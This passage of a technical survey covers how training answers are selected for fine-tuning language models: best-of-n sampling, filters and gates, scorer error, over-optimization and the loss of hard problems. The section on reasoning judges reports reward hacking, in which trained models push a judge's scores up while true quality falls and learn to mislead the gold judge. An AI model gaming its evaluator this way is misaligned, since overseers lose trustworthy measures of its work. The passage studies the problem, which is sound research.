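| Data | Scores | Gates | Penalties | Prompts with no acceptable candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, general | Reward model picks the best of 10–30; two scorers then rate the examples | Rule-based cleaning; language match; a high rating from either scorer | None | Best-of-n still returns an answer, which later filters may remove; no count |
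| Llama 3, code answers | Judge gives 0, 1 or 2 | Only a 2 passes | None | Dropped at first; Meta later revised some hard answers until they passed |
| Llama 3, mathematics | Reward models rate whole solutions and steps | Correct final answer; valid steps | None | Tree search for harder prompts; no count |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | None | Correct answer; no mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks | None | Not discussed, but keeping only correct answers implies that they drop out |
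| DeepSeek-R1, general | None described | Human check of some answers | None | Not discussed |

DeepSeek doesn't say how many answers it sampled per prompt, or how many different prompts are in the final set. If it kept every correct answer, easy prompts would contribute more examples than hard ones, an imbalance that Yao and colleagues warn about.

The report's only test of a language rule is in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. With the reward, the reasoning stayed in one language, mathematics scores were about the same, and coding scores fell slightly. Discarding mixed-language answers from an SFT set could lower scores more or less than rewarding consistency throughout training did.

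DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples, and reports that they reasoned better than the original instruction-tuned versions. Without a second set of models trained on unfiltered answers, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the correctness check, the readability rules, or having a strong model write the answers.

### Olmo 3 and its removal rates

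Other developers soon copied DeepSeek's sequence of stages. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) names the larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B as examples. The biggest change in documentation came in December 2025, when the Allen Institute for AI released the data and filtering scripts for its models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) also lists what share of the data each filter removed.

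The SFT set for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model has about 2.27 million examples. Most of the answers come from other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B wrote up to 16 solutions to each problem in one Python set, and the team kept those that passed tests written by GPT-4.1. For prompts with explicit constraints, such as a required format, a separate program checked each constraint. The mathematics data mostly came from an existing collection with 16 answers per problem. The team regenerated the collection's incomplete answers with twice the token limit and discarded any that were still unfinished.

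Everything then went through a series of gates, with no scorer to rank the survivors. They removed:

- sources with unclear or non-commercial licences
- empty or unfinished answers
- answers that failed a check specific to their subject
- mentions of other AI developers or of a model's training cut-off date
- extreme repetition, such as the same sentence ten or more times
- answers in which at least 5% of the characters were Chinese

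Some of these filters catch faults that a verifier misses. About 0.1% of QwQ-32B's responses repeated themselves extensively, but some of those still reached the correct answer.

Most gates removed between 0 and 1% of a dataset, but the totals vary widely.

| Dataset | Before filtering | After filtering | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThoughts3, regenerated answers | 1,200,000 | 1,160,972 | 97% |
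| WildChat conversations used for an earlier model | 57,407 | 45,917 | 80% |
| New WildChat conversations | 74,997 | 36,417 | 49% |
| Prompts with checkable constraints | 286,003 | 135,851 | 47% |

Nearly all the loss from WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots, came at the subject-specific stage, which for chat data uses the dataset's own tags to remove unsafe exchanges. The loss in the last row presumably comes from answers that broke a constraint, since the other gates account for less than 2%. Format, repetition and language checks therefore removed little data, while checks on content could halve a dataset.

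Ettinger and colleagues tested their choice of sources much more carefully than their filters. They started with 100,000 examples, added up to 100,000 from one source at a time, and trained a model on each mixture. The average benchmark score rose from 39.2 to between 40.9 and 47.3, depending on the source. Replacing the code examples with either of two alternatives lowered the average score to 34.5 or 36.9. They judged the filters by informally assessing answers to questions they had written themselves. They report that removing or reducing examples on irrelevant topics, such as requests for images, improved the model's behavior, but they give no figures.

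Ettinger and colleagues also found that further fine-tuning after the SFT stage on reasoning from Qwen3 32B, a strong model, made Olmo 3 worse. The same answers helped when the team paired each one with a worse answer from a much smaller model and trained Olmo 3 to prefer the better one. A score based only on the answer can't predict whether training on it will help, because that depends on what the model has already learned.

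### MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, from June 2026, describes a model trained without any answers from other companies' models. It does use a penalty, but in reinforcement learning:

R = R_task + w_lang · R_lang − w_len · ρ · |y| / ℓ_max

R_task is the reward for the task, and R_lang falls with every non-English word in the reasoning. In the length penalty, |y| is the length of the answer, ℓ_max is the maximum length, and ρ is the share of attempts at the problem that succeed. Microsoft AI set w_len to 0.25. An answer of half the maximum length therefore loses 0.10 on a problem the model solves 80% of the time and 0.025 on one it solves 20% of the time.

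This avoids much of the harm that a fixed length penalty can do on problems that need long reasoning. An SFT pipeline could do the same, since sampling several candidates per prompt already gives an estimate of ρ. Microsoft AI removed the penalty in the last stage, when answers could be up to 128,000 tokens long.

Microsoft AI also filtered the problems by success rate. The model first tried each problem 16 times, and the problem was kept only if between 5% and 80% of the attempts succeeded. The model then made 128 attempts in all, and Microsoft AI trained on the problem only if the success rate was between 10% and 80%. A problem with five successes in 128 attempts would be dropped. This suits Microsoft AI's variant of GRPO, which learns little from a problem when nearly all attempts fail. For SFT, the same five correct answers would be usable, and perhaps especially valuable.

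Some problems look hard only because the answer key is wrong. To find these, Microsoft AI had four models of different strengths attempt each problem. If the strongest model rarely matched the key, a judge compared its most common answer with the official one, without knowing which was which. If the judge preferred the model's answer, the pipeline dropped the problem as probably faulty. Otherwise, it kept the problem as a hard one. When the key is wrong, a simple correctness filter discards correct solutions and keeps any that match the error.

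SFT had a supporting role in this project. Microsoft AI used it to move skills from one reinforcement-learning run to another, for instance after a run had failed or when a better base model was ready. The training examples were answers that the model had produced during earlier reinforcement learning. The company tested several ways of choosing them:

- About a million examples were enough to match the model that wrote them.
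- Including answers with wrong final results worked about as well as using only correct ones.
- Random selection beat choosing the shortest answers, and also beat filters based on rules of thumb.
- With a fixed number of tokens, more prompts helped more than more answers per prompt.

Microsoft AI still used only correct answers, because it had far more than a million of them, and it could filter out answers that exploited flaws in the reward. These results are direct evidence about selection, which most laboratory reports lack, but they are reported without scores. The company was also choosing a starting point for more reinforcement learning, where varied answers give the model room to explore. Random selection preserves that variety. Stricter filtering might work better for a developer who plans to release the model straight after SFT.

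### Filtering a billion pairs

*FineInstructions* (January 2026) generates one answer per instruction, then keeps or discards it. The dataset has more than a billion pairs of instructions and answers, so best-of-n selection would take a great deal of compute.

It begins with about 18 million templates, which a small model made by replacing names and other details in real questions with blanks. For each web document, a search model finds six templates that the document could answer. Another model, with about 3 billion parameters, fills in the blanks and builds an answer from the text. At least 80% of each answer must be copied from the document. To save computation, the model writes only the beginning and end of a long excerpt, and a script inserts the rest.

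The small judge then applies its cut-off of 4 out of 5. It catches padded or irrelevant answers, badly filled templates and claims that the document doesn't support. Losing a question matters less here than in a pipeline with a fixed set of problems, because the same document supplies up to five others. A further limit on length leaves about three pairs per document.

The researchers pre-trained models from scratch on the pairs, so this is not SFT in the usual sense, although each example has the same form. With the same source documents and number of training tokens, models trained on the pairs gave better free-form answers than models trained on the original text. They also beat models trained on synthetic data from earlier methods, such as rephrasing web documents. These comparisons test the whole conversion from web page to question and answer and don't isolate the judge's effect, so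 a version without the judge might have done nearly as well.

### Reports from the second half of 2026

Recent reports on agents rely heavily on pass-or-fail tests, because a program can often check whether an agent finished its task. *Marathoner* (2026) describes training a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on successful runs by Kimi K3, a much larger model. Kimi K3 worked on 53,000 tasks through three agent programs, and a run counted as successful only if it passed every test. This left 14,159 runs from Claude Code, 13,583 from Codex and 13,078 from OpenClaw. If each program attempted every task once, about three quarters of the runs failed. The share of tasks with no successful run would be smaller, since a task that failed in one program could have succeeded in another.

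*Zephyrus-R1* (2026), on a weather-reporting agent, describes a pipeline that first removes any run that lacks a fully correct answer, doesn't use the required tool or doesn't end in a valid format. It then keeps at most two runs per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. This ordering needs no penalty sizes and isn't affected by changes in a scorer's scale. It also lets the model learn from runs in which it made a mistake and fixed it, although cleaner runs come first.

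The pass rate depends heavily on the model that writes the answers. In *Zephyrus-R1*, 31.7% of runs from the 4-billion-parameter model earned full credit with the required tool, compared with 55.0% for the 27-billion-parameter model. The same filters therefore leave the weaker model with much less data to learn from.

Two other pipelines reuse the older steps. Like DeepSeek, *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* uses rejection sampling between two stages of reinforcement learning and then retrains from the original pre-trained model. Each type of task has its own threshold, taken from the reward in the first stage. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for format and for the quality of the reasoning and answer. Another filter removes questions about the model itself, because a separate dataset covers them.

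*EmbodiedMind* (2026) states more explicitly than most reports which prompts it drops. Its pipeline samples several answers to each prompt and sorts the prompts by how many answers are correct. The SFT set includes prompts with a mixture of right and wrong answers, along with a limited share of those that the model always gets right. It excludes prompts with no correct answer, both to keep wrong answers out of the data and to avoid tasks far beyond the model's ability early in training. Removing the wrong answers is enough to achieve the first aim. Whether to drop the prompt as well depends on whether the model could learn from a correct answer obtained from a stronger model or through more attempts. Meta's experience with code suggests that models sometimes can.

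## When the scorer is wrong: how selection magnifies errors

Suppose a scorer grades eight candidates that are all equally good. No scorer is perfectly accurate, so the scores will differ, and best-of-n selection will keep the candidate that the scorer overrates most. Real candidates differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average, but its score also tends to be too high. Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that a large scoring error will determine the winner.

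### How much of the winner's lead is luck

In a simple model, a candidate's score S is the sum of its true quality X and the scorer's error Z. If X and Z are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then S has variance 2 and standard deviation √2. The largest of eight standard normal draws averages 1.42, so the highest-scoring of eight candidates has an average score of 1.42 × √2, or about 2.0.

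Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for the true quality behind a score s:

E[X | S = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The last fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real quality. Here it is one half, so the winner's true quality averages about 1.0, and the other 1.0 in its score is error. A perfect scorer would have picked a candidate with a quality of 1.42.

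This amount of error is realistic. A scorer with this much error puts two random candidates in the right order 75% of the time. The 11-billion-parameter reward model of Liu, Zhao and colleagues reached 70% to 73%, although noise in the human labels may explain some of its errors. The same arithmetic applies to any learned scorer, including what Anthropic calls a preference model.

Scorer error also affects thresholds. If a pipeline accepts candidates that score at least 2.0, one that scores exactly 2.0 has an expected quality of only 1.0, and about 8% of such candidates are worse than average.

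### When a few errors are very large

When the scorer's errors are normally distributed, drawing more candidates always raises the winner's average quality. At n = 64, the winner's score averages 3.3 and its quality averages 1.7. The score overstates quality by more than at n = 8, but the quality is still higher.

Normally distributed errors are rarely extreme, but real scorers can have blind spots that cause extreme errors. Patel's reward model, for example, may give top scores to well-formatted nonsense. Suppose one candidate in a hundred has a feature that adds 10 points to its score but is unrelated to its quality, and all other errors stay the same. The table compares the cases with and without this feature.

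| Candidates | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's quality, normal errors | Winner's score, with the flaw | Winner's quality, with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 25 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| 64 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 6.6 | 0.9 |

A candidate with the feature nearly always wins. The chance that a prompt has at least one such candidate is 8% with 8 candidates and 47% with 64. When there is exactly one, the pipeline in effect picks an answer at random, because the feature is unrelated to quality. Going from 8 candidates to 64 therefore more than doubles the winner's average score without changing its quality, and takes eight times as much sampling. If the feature tended to occur in bad answers, quality would fall.

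Heavier-tailed errors are worse. A very high score is good evidence of high quality when errors are normally distributed, but it is mostly evidence of an error when the scorer sometimes makes enormous ones. Developers can use a rule penalty or a gate to guard against a flaw they know about, but that doesn't help with flaws they haven't noticed.

### How far best-of-n moves the answers

Best-of-n selection changes how often each possible answer appears, but it doesn't write new answers. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely selection has made each answer, averaged over the selected answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

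To see how this depends on n, rank all the answers the model could give by score, and let u be an answer's position in the ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere. The best of n falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the winners gives

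KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence between the best-of-n distribution and the original model's is about 1.2 nats at n = 8 and 3.2 nats at n = 64. Each doubling of n adds at most about 0.7 nats.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which many researchers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. Selection can at most double the probability of the better one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. It is therefore nearly exact for a paragraph, since any exact wording is very improbable, but it can be far too high for a one-word answer.

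Beirami and colleagues also show that the scorer ranks the winner above a fresh answer from the original model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, or 89% at n = 8. This rate doesn't measure true quality.

If a threshold accepts a share a of the candidates, the divergence is log(1/a), which is 0.69 nats when half pass. In each case, the number describes the selected training answers. A model fine-tuned on them may diverge more or less, and repeated rounds of selection can increase its divergence.

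### Measuring over-optimization

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurement of how true quality changes as selection gets stronger. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. Then they selected answers with a proxy and scored the selected answers with the gold model.

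As n increased, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The fall is called over-optimization. With d standing for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α sets how fast quality improves at first and β sets how fast the scorer's errors cancel the gain. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back at its starting point at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then confirmed that it predicted the results up to 60,000.

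The constants depend on the scorer. Larger proxies had a smaller β and a higher peak, and more training data also helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the model writing the answers mattered much less, since quality peaked at nearly the same divergence with 1.2 billion parameters as with 6 billion.

If all errors were normally distributed and independent of quality, the gold score could not have fallen. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to unusual answers. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and then keep giving higher scores for length to answers that are already far too long.

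For an SFT pipeline, its own position on this curve matters more than the curve's far end. Llama 3's 10 to 30 candidates per prompt correspond to d between about 1.2 and 1.6, compared with 3.2 at n = 60,000. In that range, a good reward model may still be well short of its peak, but a small one with little training data may already be near or past it. The experiment also doesn't measure errors that the gold model shares with its proxies, because it counts the gold model as correct by definition.

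*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't reduce the problem in these methods and may have made it worse, so removing one known fault is not always enough.

Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, now have one. They treat selection as choosing among normally distributed qualities with only M pairwise comparisons to go on, and prove that the gain in true quality can't exceed

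σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the allowed KL divergence, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), stronger selection can't raise this ceiling, and only more comparisons can.

Their experiment used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. Each proxy's highest gold score grew roughly in line with √log M. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well, but √log M fitted the larger ones better. The pattern held even when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

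The peak gain grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. If it were exactly proportional to √log M, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by only 40%. The result also suggests matching n to the scorer, because the divergence of best-of-n is roughly log n. A reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons can't support as many candidates as one trained on a few hundred thousand.

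### Errors among the best answers

The density n·uⁿ⁻¹ also shows which scoring errors matter. With eight candidates, the winner comes from the top tenth of the score distribution 57% of the time and from the bottom half 0.4%. With 64, it comes from the top tenth 99.9% of the time. Confusing bad answers with terrible ones therefore does little harm, but if the scorer can't tell good answers from excellent ones, most of the benefit of sampling more is lost.

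In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this argument for reinforcement learning, where reweighting answers by exp(r/β) gives most of the weight to the highest rewards. They calculated the effect of a scorer that ranks some answers in exactly the reverse order. If the errors are among the best answers, results look acceptable under light optimization but collapse under heavier optimization. If the scorer ranks only the top 10% correctly, results soon come close to those of a perfect scorer. The calculation assumes the score depends only on true quality, so it leaves out random error.

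Training a scorer on excellent answers is difficult because the model being fine-tuned rarely writes any. Developers can take them from a stronger model, but a reward model may then learn the stronger model's style instead of what makes the answers good. Zhang and colleagues found that adding 5,000 such answers to a reward model's training data didn't help.

Their alternative is a rubric for each prompt. GPT-4.1 writes a first list of yes-or-no criteria from the prompt alone, then compares two strong answers and adds criteria that distinguish them. In later rounds, the current rubric scores all the available answers and GPT-4.1 compares the top two. In one medical example, two answers tied until the new rubric required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one mentioned.

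Zhang and colleagues used these rubrics as rewards to train Qwen3-8B-Base. "Good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse set from several strong models. The accuracy columns show how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about which of two answers was better, for pairs from a stronger and a weaker model. The last two columns show how often models trained on health prompts beat Qwen3-8B and how they scored on HealthBench.

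| Rubric | Accuracy, strong answers | Accuracy, weak answers | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt only | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% | 30.0 |
| Refined on one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% | 29.1 |
| Refined on one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% | 31.6 |
| Refined on four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% | 33.5 |
| Refined on four diverse great pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% | 35.1 |

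The first rubric was much worse at telling strong answers apart than weak ones, partly because ties count as errors and strong answers often tie. Refining it on pairs of great answers raised its accuracy on strong answers, where it had been lowest. The trained models also improved, including on general and financial prompts. The results don't fit the theory perfectly, because refining the rubric on diverse pairs produced the best model despite slightly lower accuracy on strong answers.

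GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the win rates, so part of that gain may reflect its own preferences. The HealthBench scores are better evidence because experts wrote the criteria. In longer training runs, the refined rubrics delayed over-optimization but didn't prevent it. Plain SFT on two Gemini 2.5 Pro answers per prompt reached a health win rate of 25.8%, higher than reinforcement learning with the first rubric.

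A scorer for SFT selection is best tested on pairs of candidates that it already rates highly. Accuracy on random pairs includes many easy comparisons between good and bad answers, which rarely determine the best-of-n choice.

### Does a more accurate judge give better results?

Developers may want to choose a judge by its accuracy on a fixed test set because that is easy to measure. Two studies from 2026 tested whether this accuracy predicts how useful the judge will be.

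In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the judge models fixed and varied how the judges gave verdicts. The judges either marked each criterion in a rubric true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. They explained each verdict beforehand, afterwards or not at all, and assessed the criteria one at a time or all in one call. The researchers measured accuracy against labels from three stronger models. They also used each set-up as the reward for training two small Qwen models on medical and scientific questions, and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results.

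Training on a judge's ratings produced better models than training on its true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings did better in seven of eight, even though its ratings were less accurate than its verdicts in all four settings tested. The likely reason is that ratings produce fewer ties, and so fewer groups of identical scores, which GRPO can't learn from. Ties also weaken best-of-n selection, because the pipeline has to choose arbitrarily among the tied top candidates.

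In the other two tests, the more accurate judging methods were mostly also the more useful ones. Having the judge explain after giving its verdict produced the best-trained model in 12 of 16 settings and the highest accuracy in five of eight. Assessing all the criteria in one call was cheaper, but it lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings and produced better-trained models in only six of 16. So accuracy matters, but a slightly less accurate judge that makes finer distinctions can be more useful.

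Zhang, Li and colleagues also tested best-of-n directly. Two models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered 200 medical and 200 scientific questions up to 40 times each. The judge received the question, the rubric and one answer at a time, and gave each answer a single score from 0 to 100. The pipeline kept the answer with the highest score, or the one generated first if there was a tie. GPT-OSS-120B then graded the selected answer separately on each criterion.

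The selected answers beat a single answer in all 32 settings. The average gain was 7.8 points with four candidates and 17.2 with 40, or 2.2 times as much. That is about what normally distributed errors would produce, since the expected maximum of 40 normal draws is 2.1 times that of four. There was no sign of over-optimization, but the judge and the grader used the same rubric, so the grader couldn't detect anything the rubric left out. The researchers also didn't fine-tune a model on the selected answers or compare more and less accurate judges at choosing them.

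Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a wider gap between accuracy and usefulness. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate a gold judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Some of the smaller judges scored immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers then used each smaller judge as the reward in reinforcement learning and had the gold judge grade the resulting models.

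Every judge without reasoning led to severe reward hacking, in which the training judge's scores approached the maximum while the gold judge's scores fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric written by the gold judge raised its agreement with the gold judge from 87.8 to 89.7, on a scale where 100 is perfect, but the models trained with it still hacked the reward. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first had a lower agreement of 85.9, but the gold judge's scores kept rising for the models trained with it. Another version of that reasoning judge, trained without examples of the gold judge's reasoning, had an agreement of 85.1 and did lead to hacking. Differences of a few points in average agreement were therefore a poor predictor of how a judge would perform in training.

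This is consistent with *Chasing the Tail*, where better rubrics also only delayed the decline, but it makes rubrics look less like a complete remedy. High gold scores were unreliable as well. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the models trained with reasoning judges had learned to mislead the gold judge too.

Best-of-n selection is less exposed to this danger than reinforcement learning. It can only select from what the current model already writes, so a single round can't develop a way to exploit the scorer's errors over a thousand training steps. Repeated rounds could reinforce an exploit that the first round happened to select, which is a good reason to have people read some of the selected outputs after each round.

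### FALCON: a filter checked against human labels

*FALCON* (Lee, Rumsey and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter in enough detail to count its mistakes. The paper's pipeline generates training data for models that turn questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A model writes an SQL query and then a question that the query should answer. Sometimes the two don't match, for instance when the question is about an average but the query returns a maximum.

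The filter is a small model, ModernBERT, that estimates the match from 0 to 1. Lee and colleagues trained it on more than 9,000 examples from an existing dataset, half of them with deliberate errors added. The target score for each example combined rule penalties with a model's measure of similarity between the generated question and a human-written one. Similarity counted for 40%. The other 60% was a score that started at 1 and was multiplied by 0.7 for each table name, column name or value that was missing or wrong. Each deliberate error then reduced the combined score by 10%. In one example, a similarity of 0.67 and two wrong names gave 0.4 × 0.67 + 0.6 × 0.49 = 0.56, and one deliberate error reduced that to 0.51. These target scores had a correlation of 0.70 with human ratings, so the filter was trained on noisy targets.

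The pipeline keeps pairs that score at least 0.6. On 181 human-labelled pairs, the filter kept 92.81% of the correct pairs and rejected 71% of the bad ones (its specificity). Its F1 score, which combines the share of correct pairs it keeps with the share of kept pairs that are correct, was 94%. These percentages imply the following counts.

| | Kept | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pairs | 142 | 11 | 153 |
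| Bad pairs | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 150 | 31 | 181 |

Lee and colleagues report that the filter cut bad examples from 16% (28 of 181) to 4% (8 of 181). The 4% is a share of the original data, including pairs the filter removed. In the filtered set, 8 of 150 pairs are bad, or 5.3%. By that measure, the filter still cuts the share of bad pairs by about two thirds, but it also removes 11 correct pairs.

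The F1 score makes the filter look better than it is. Since 84% of the pairs were correct before filtering, keeping all 181 would give an F1 of 92%. Specificity is more informative here, but it was measured on only 28 bad pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 85%. The reported results also use each filter's best threshold, which probably makes them look slightly better.

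The alternatives did worse. A 70-billion-parameter Llama judge kept 95% of the correct pairs but removed only 8 of the 28 bad ones. Two other filters kept a pair only if a model could reproduce its query in three attempts. They removed nearly all the bad pairs but also more than 90% of the correct ones.

FALCON's filter keeps 150 of 181 pairs, a divergence of 0.19 nats, compared with up to 1.2 for best-of-8, so selection can magnify the filter's errors much less. Most of the pairs it keeps are correct because most of the pairs the generator wrote were correct. If half the pairs in the pool were bad, the same error rates would leave 24% of the kept pairs bad.

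Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the finished FALCON data. It reproduced the reference query exactly in 13.8% of FALCON's own test questions, compared with 0.05% for the same model trained on Spider, an older human-written dataset. On Spider's test questions, the model trained on FALCON scored 0.8% and the one trained on Spider scored 36%. Replacing 5% of the FALCON data with Spider examples raised the 0.8% to 27%. The filter's effect on the trained model is unknown, because the researchers didn't compare the test results of models trained on filtered and unfiltered pairs. They did fine-tune a model on unfiltered pairs, but used it only as one of the rival filters.

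## The hard problems that drop out: DART-Math and its successors

A filter can distort a training set even if it judges every answer correctly. If it keeps only correct answers, the problems that the model rarely solves are the most likely to have no answers left. Those problems then drop out of the training set, although they may be the most useful to train on.

### How the loss depends on difficulty

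Suppose each candidate for a prompt passes the filter with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all n candidates fail, which makes the prompt a lost prompt, is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With eight candidates, the chance of dropping out is 0.4% for an easy prompt with p = 0.5 and 66% for a hard one with p = 0.05. With 64 candidates, the hard prompt's chance falls to about 4%.

If a pipeline generates eight candidates for each of 500 easy prompts and 500 hard ones, with pass rates of 50% and 5%, about 498 easy prompts but only 168 hard ones will have at least one candidate that passes. The hard prompts' share of the set then falls from 50% to 25%. The imbalance is worse if the pipeline keeps every candidate that passes, because the easy prompts supply about 2,000 training examples and the hard ones about 200, or 9% of the total.

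Drawing 64 candidates for every prompt corrects only the first imbalance. Nearly all the hard prompts stay in the dataset, but they supply only 1,600 examples while the easy ones supply 16,000, so the hard prompts' share is still 9%. To change that share, the pipeline has to limit how many answers it keeps per prompt or sample the hard prompts more often.

Keeping the chance of loss below 5% takes about 3/p candidates, which is 60 for p = 0.05 and 300 for p = 0.01. If p is zero, no number is enough. Small increases in n therefore help only prompts of middling difficulty. Going from 8 candidates to 16 lowers the chance of loss from 66% to 44% at p = 0.05, but only from 99.2% to 98.4% at p = 0.001. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) extends this point to temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. Questions much too hard for the sampling budget almost always stay unsolved,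 however a developer divides the attempts among temperatures.

### What DART-Math found

*DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured the loss of hard problems in MetaMathQA, then one of the most effective synthetic datasets for mathematics. GPT-3.5 had written several solutions to each training problem in MATH, a collection of competition problems with difficulty levels from 1 to 5, and a filter had removed the wrong solutions. Level 5 was the largest group in MATH, but after filtering, 51.1% of its problems had no solution left and the level supplied only 10.5% of the examples.

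Many of the lost problems were probably solvable. The researchers found that DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a small model trained for mathematics, solved 90% of MATH's test problems at least once within somewhat more than 100 attempts, and over 99% with enough attempts. But this is a different model, and the test problems cover all levels, so the results don't show that GPT-3.5 could have solved the lost problems.

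Tong and colleagues then built two datasets with DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, measuring each problem's difficulty by its share of wrong answers. For Uniform, they sampled solutions to each problem until 40 were correct. For Prop2Diff, they raised the target in proportion to difficulty, up to 192 correct solutions for the hardest problems. A cap on attempts ends sampling on problems the model can't solve, but every other problem gets at least one solution.

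For comparison, the same model produced a standard set with an equal number of attempts per problem. Each of the three datasets had about 590,000 examples. The table shows the results of fine-tuning four models on these datasets, both averaged over six mathematics benchmarks and for MATH alone.

| Model | Average, standard | Average, Uniform | Average, Prop2Diff | MATH, standard | MATH, Prop2Diff |
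|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.8 | 38.7 | 45.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.7 | 39.7 | 46.6 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3 | 49.2 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5 | 49.1 | 49.3 | 53.1 | 56.1 |

Both schemes raised the average for every model, but the two stronger models gained only about a point. The researchers suspect that these models had already learned most of what they could from the problems, so new problems would have helped more than new solutions. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Prop2Diff, which favours hard problems, scored 0.6 to 1.4 points below the standard set for all four models.

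When the researchers added a correct solution for each problem missing from the standard set, scores on MATH hardly changed, so lost prompts may not be the main harm. Hard problems seem to need many solutions each. But when the dataset was small, guaranteeing every easy problem a solution raised GSM8K accuracy by about 8 points.

Uniform needed about 5 million attempts to bring 90% of the problems up to their target, and Prop2Diff needed more than 15 million. The researchers went past 95%, which took roughly 150 million attempts and 160 GPU-days. They suggest that stopping at 85% or 90% might have worked nearly as well.

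*From Weeks to Hours* (2026) describes a pipeline that favours hard problems by choosing among prompts instead. The pipeline splits each source's problems into an easier and a harder group and discards the easier group. It then gives each source a share of the dataset proportional to e^d, where d is the average difficulty of its remaining problems, so a source whose average is one unit higher gets about 2.7 times as many examples. The GSM8K result from *DART-Math* suggests some caution about discarding easy problems, at least for a model that hasn't yet mastered them.

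### Giving unsolved problems more attempts

A pipeline can save computation by giving extra attempts only to problems it hasn't yet solved. In *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave every problem two attempts, then gave the unsolved ones ten more and those still unsolved another 100. With the 500 easy and 500 hard prompts above, this schedule would use about 35,000 attempts and leave around two prompts unsolved, whereas giving every prompt 112 attempts would use 112,000. If the pipeline kept every correct answer, hard prompts would supply 59% of the examples under this schedule, compared with 9% if every prompt got the same number of attempts.

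The study gives only weak evidence that this helps the trained model. Liu and colleagues applied the schedule to 5,000 problems and added the solutions to a set of examples in which the model corrects its own work. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the larger set raised four of seven benchmark scores and lowered three. MATH500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, rose from 75.4% to 76.0%, while AIME 2024, a 30-problem contest, fell from 16.7% to 13.3%, a difference of one problem. Liu and colleagues did not compare the schedule with an equal number of attempts per problem, so its effect is unknown.

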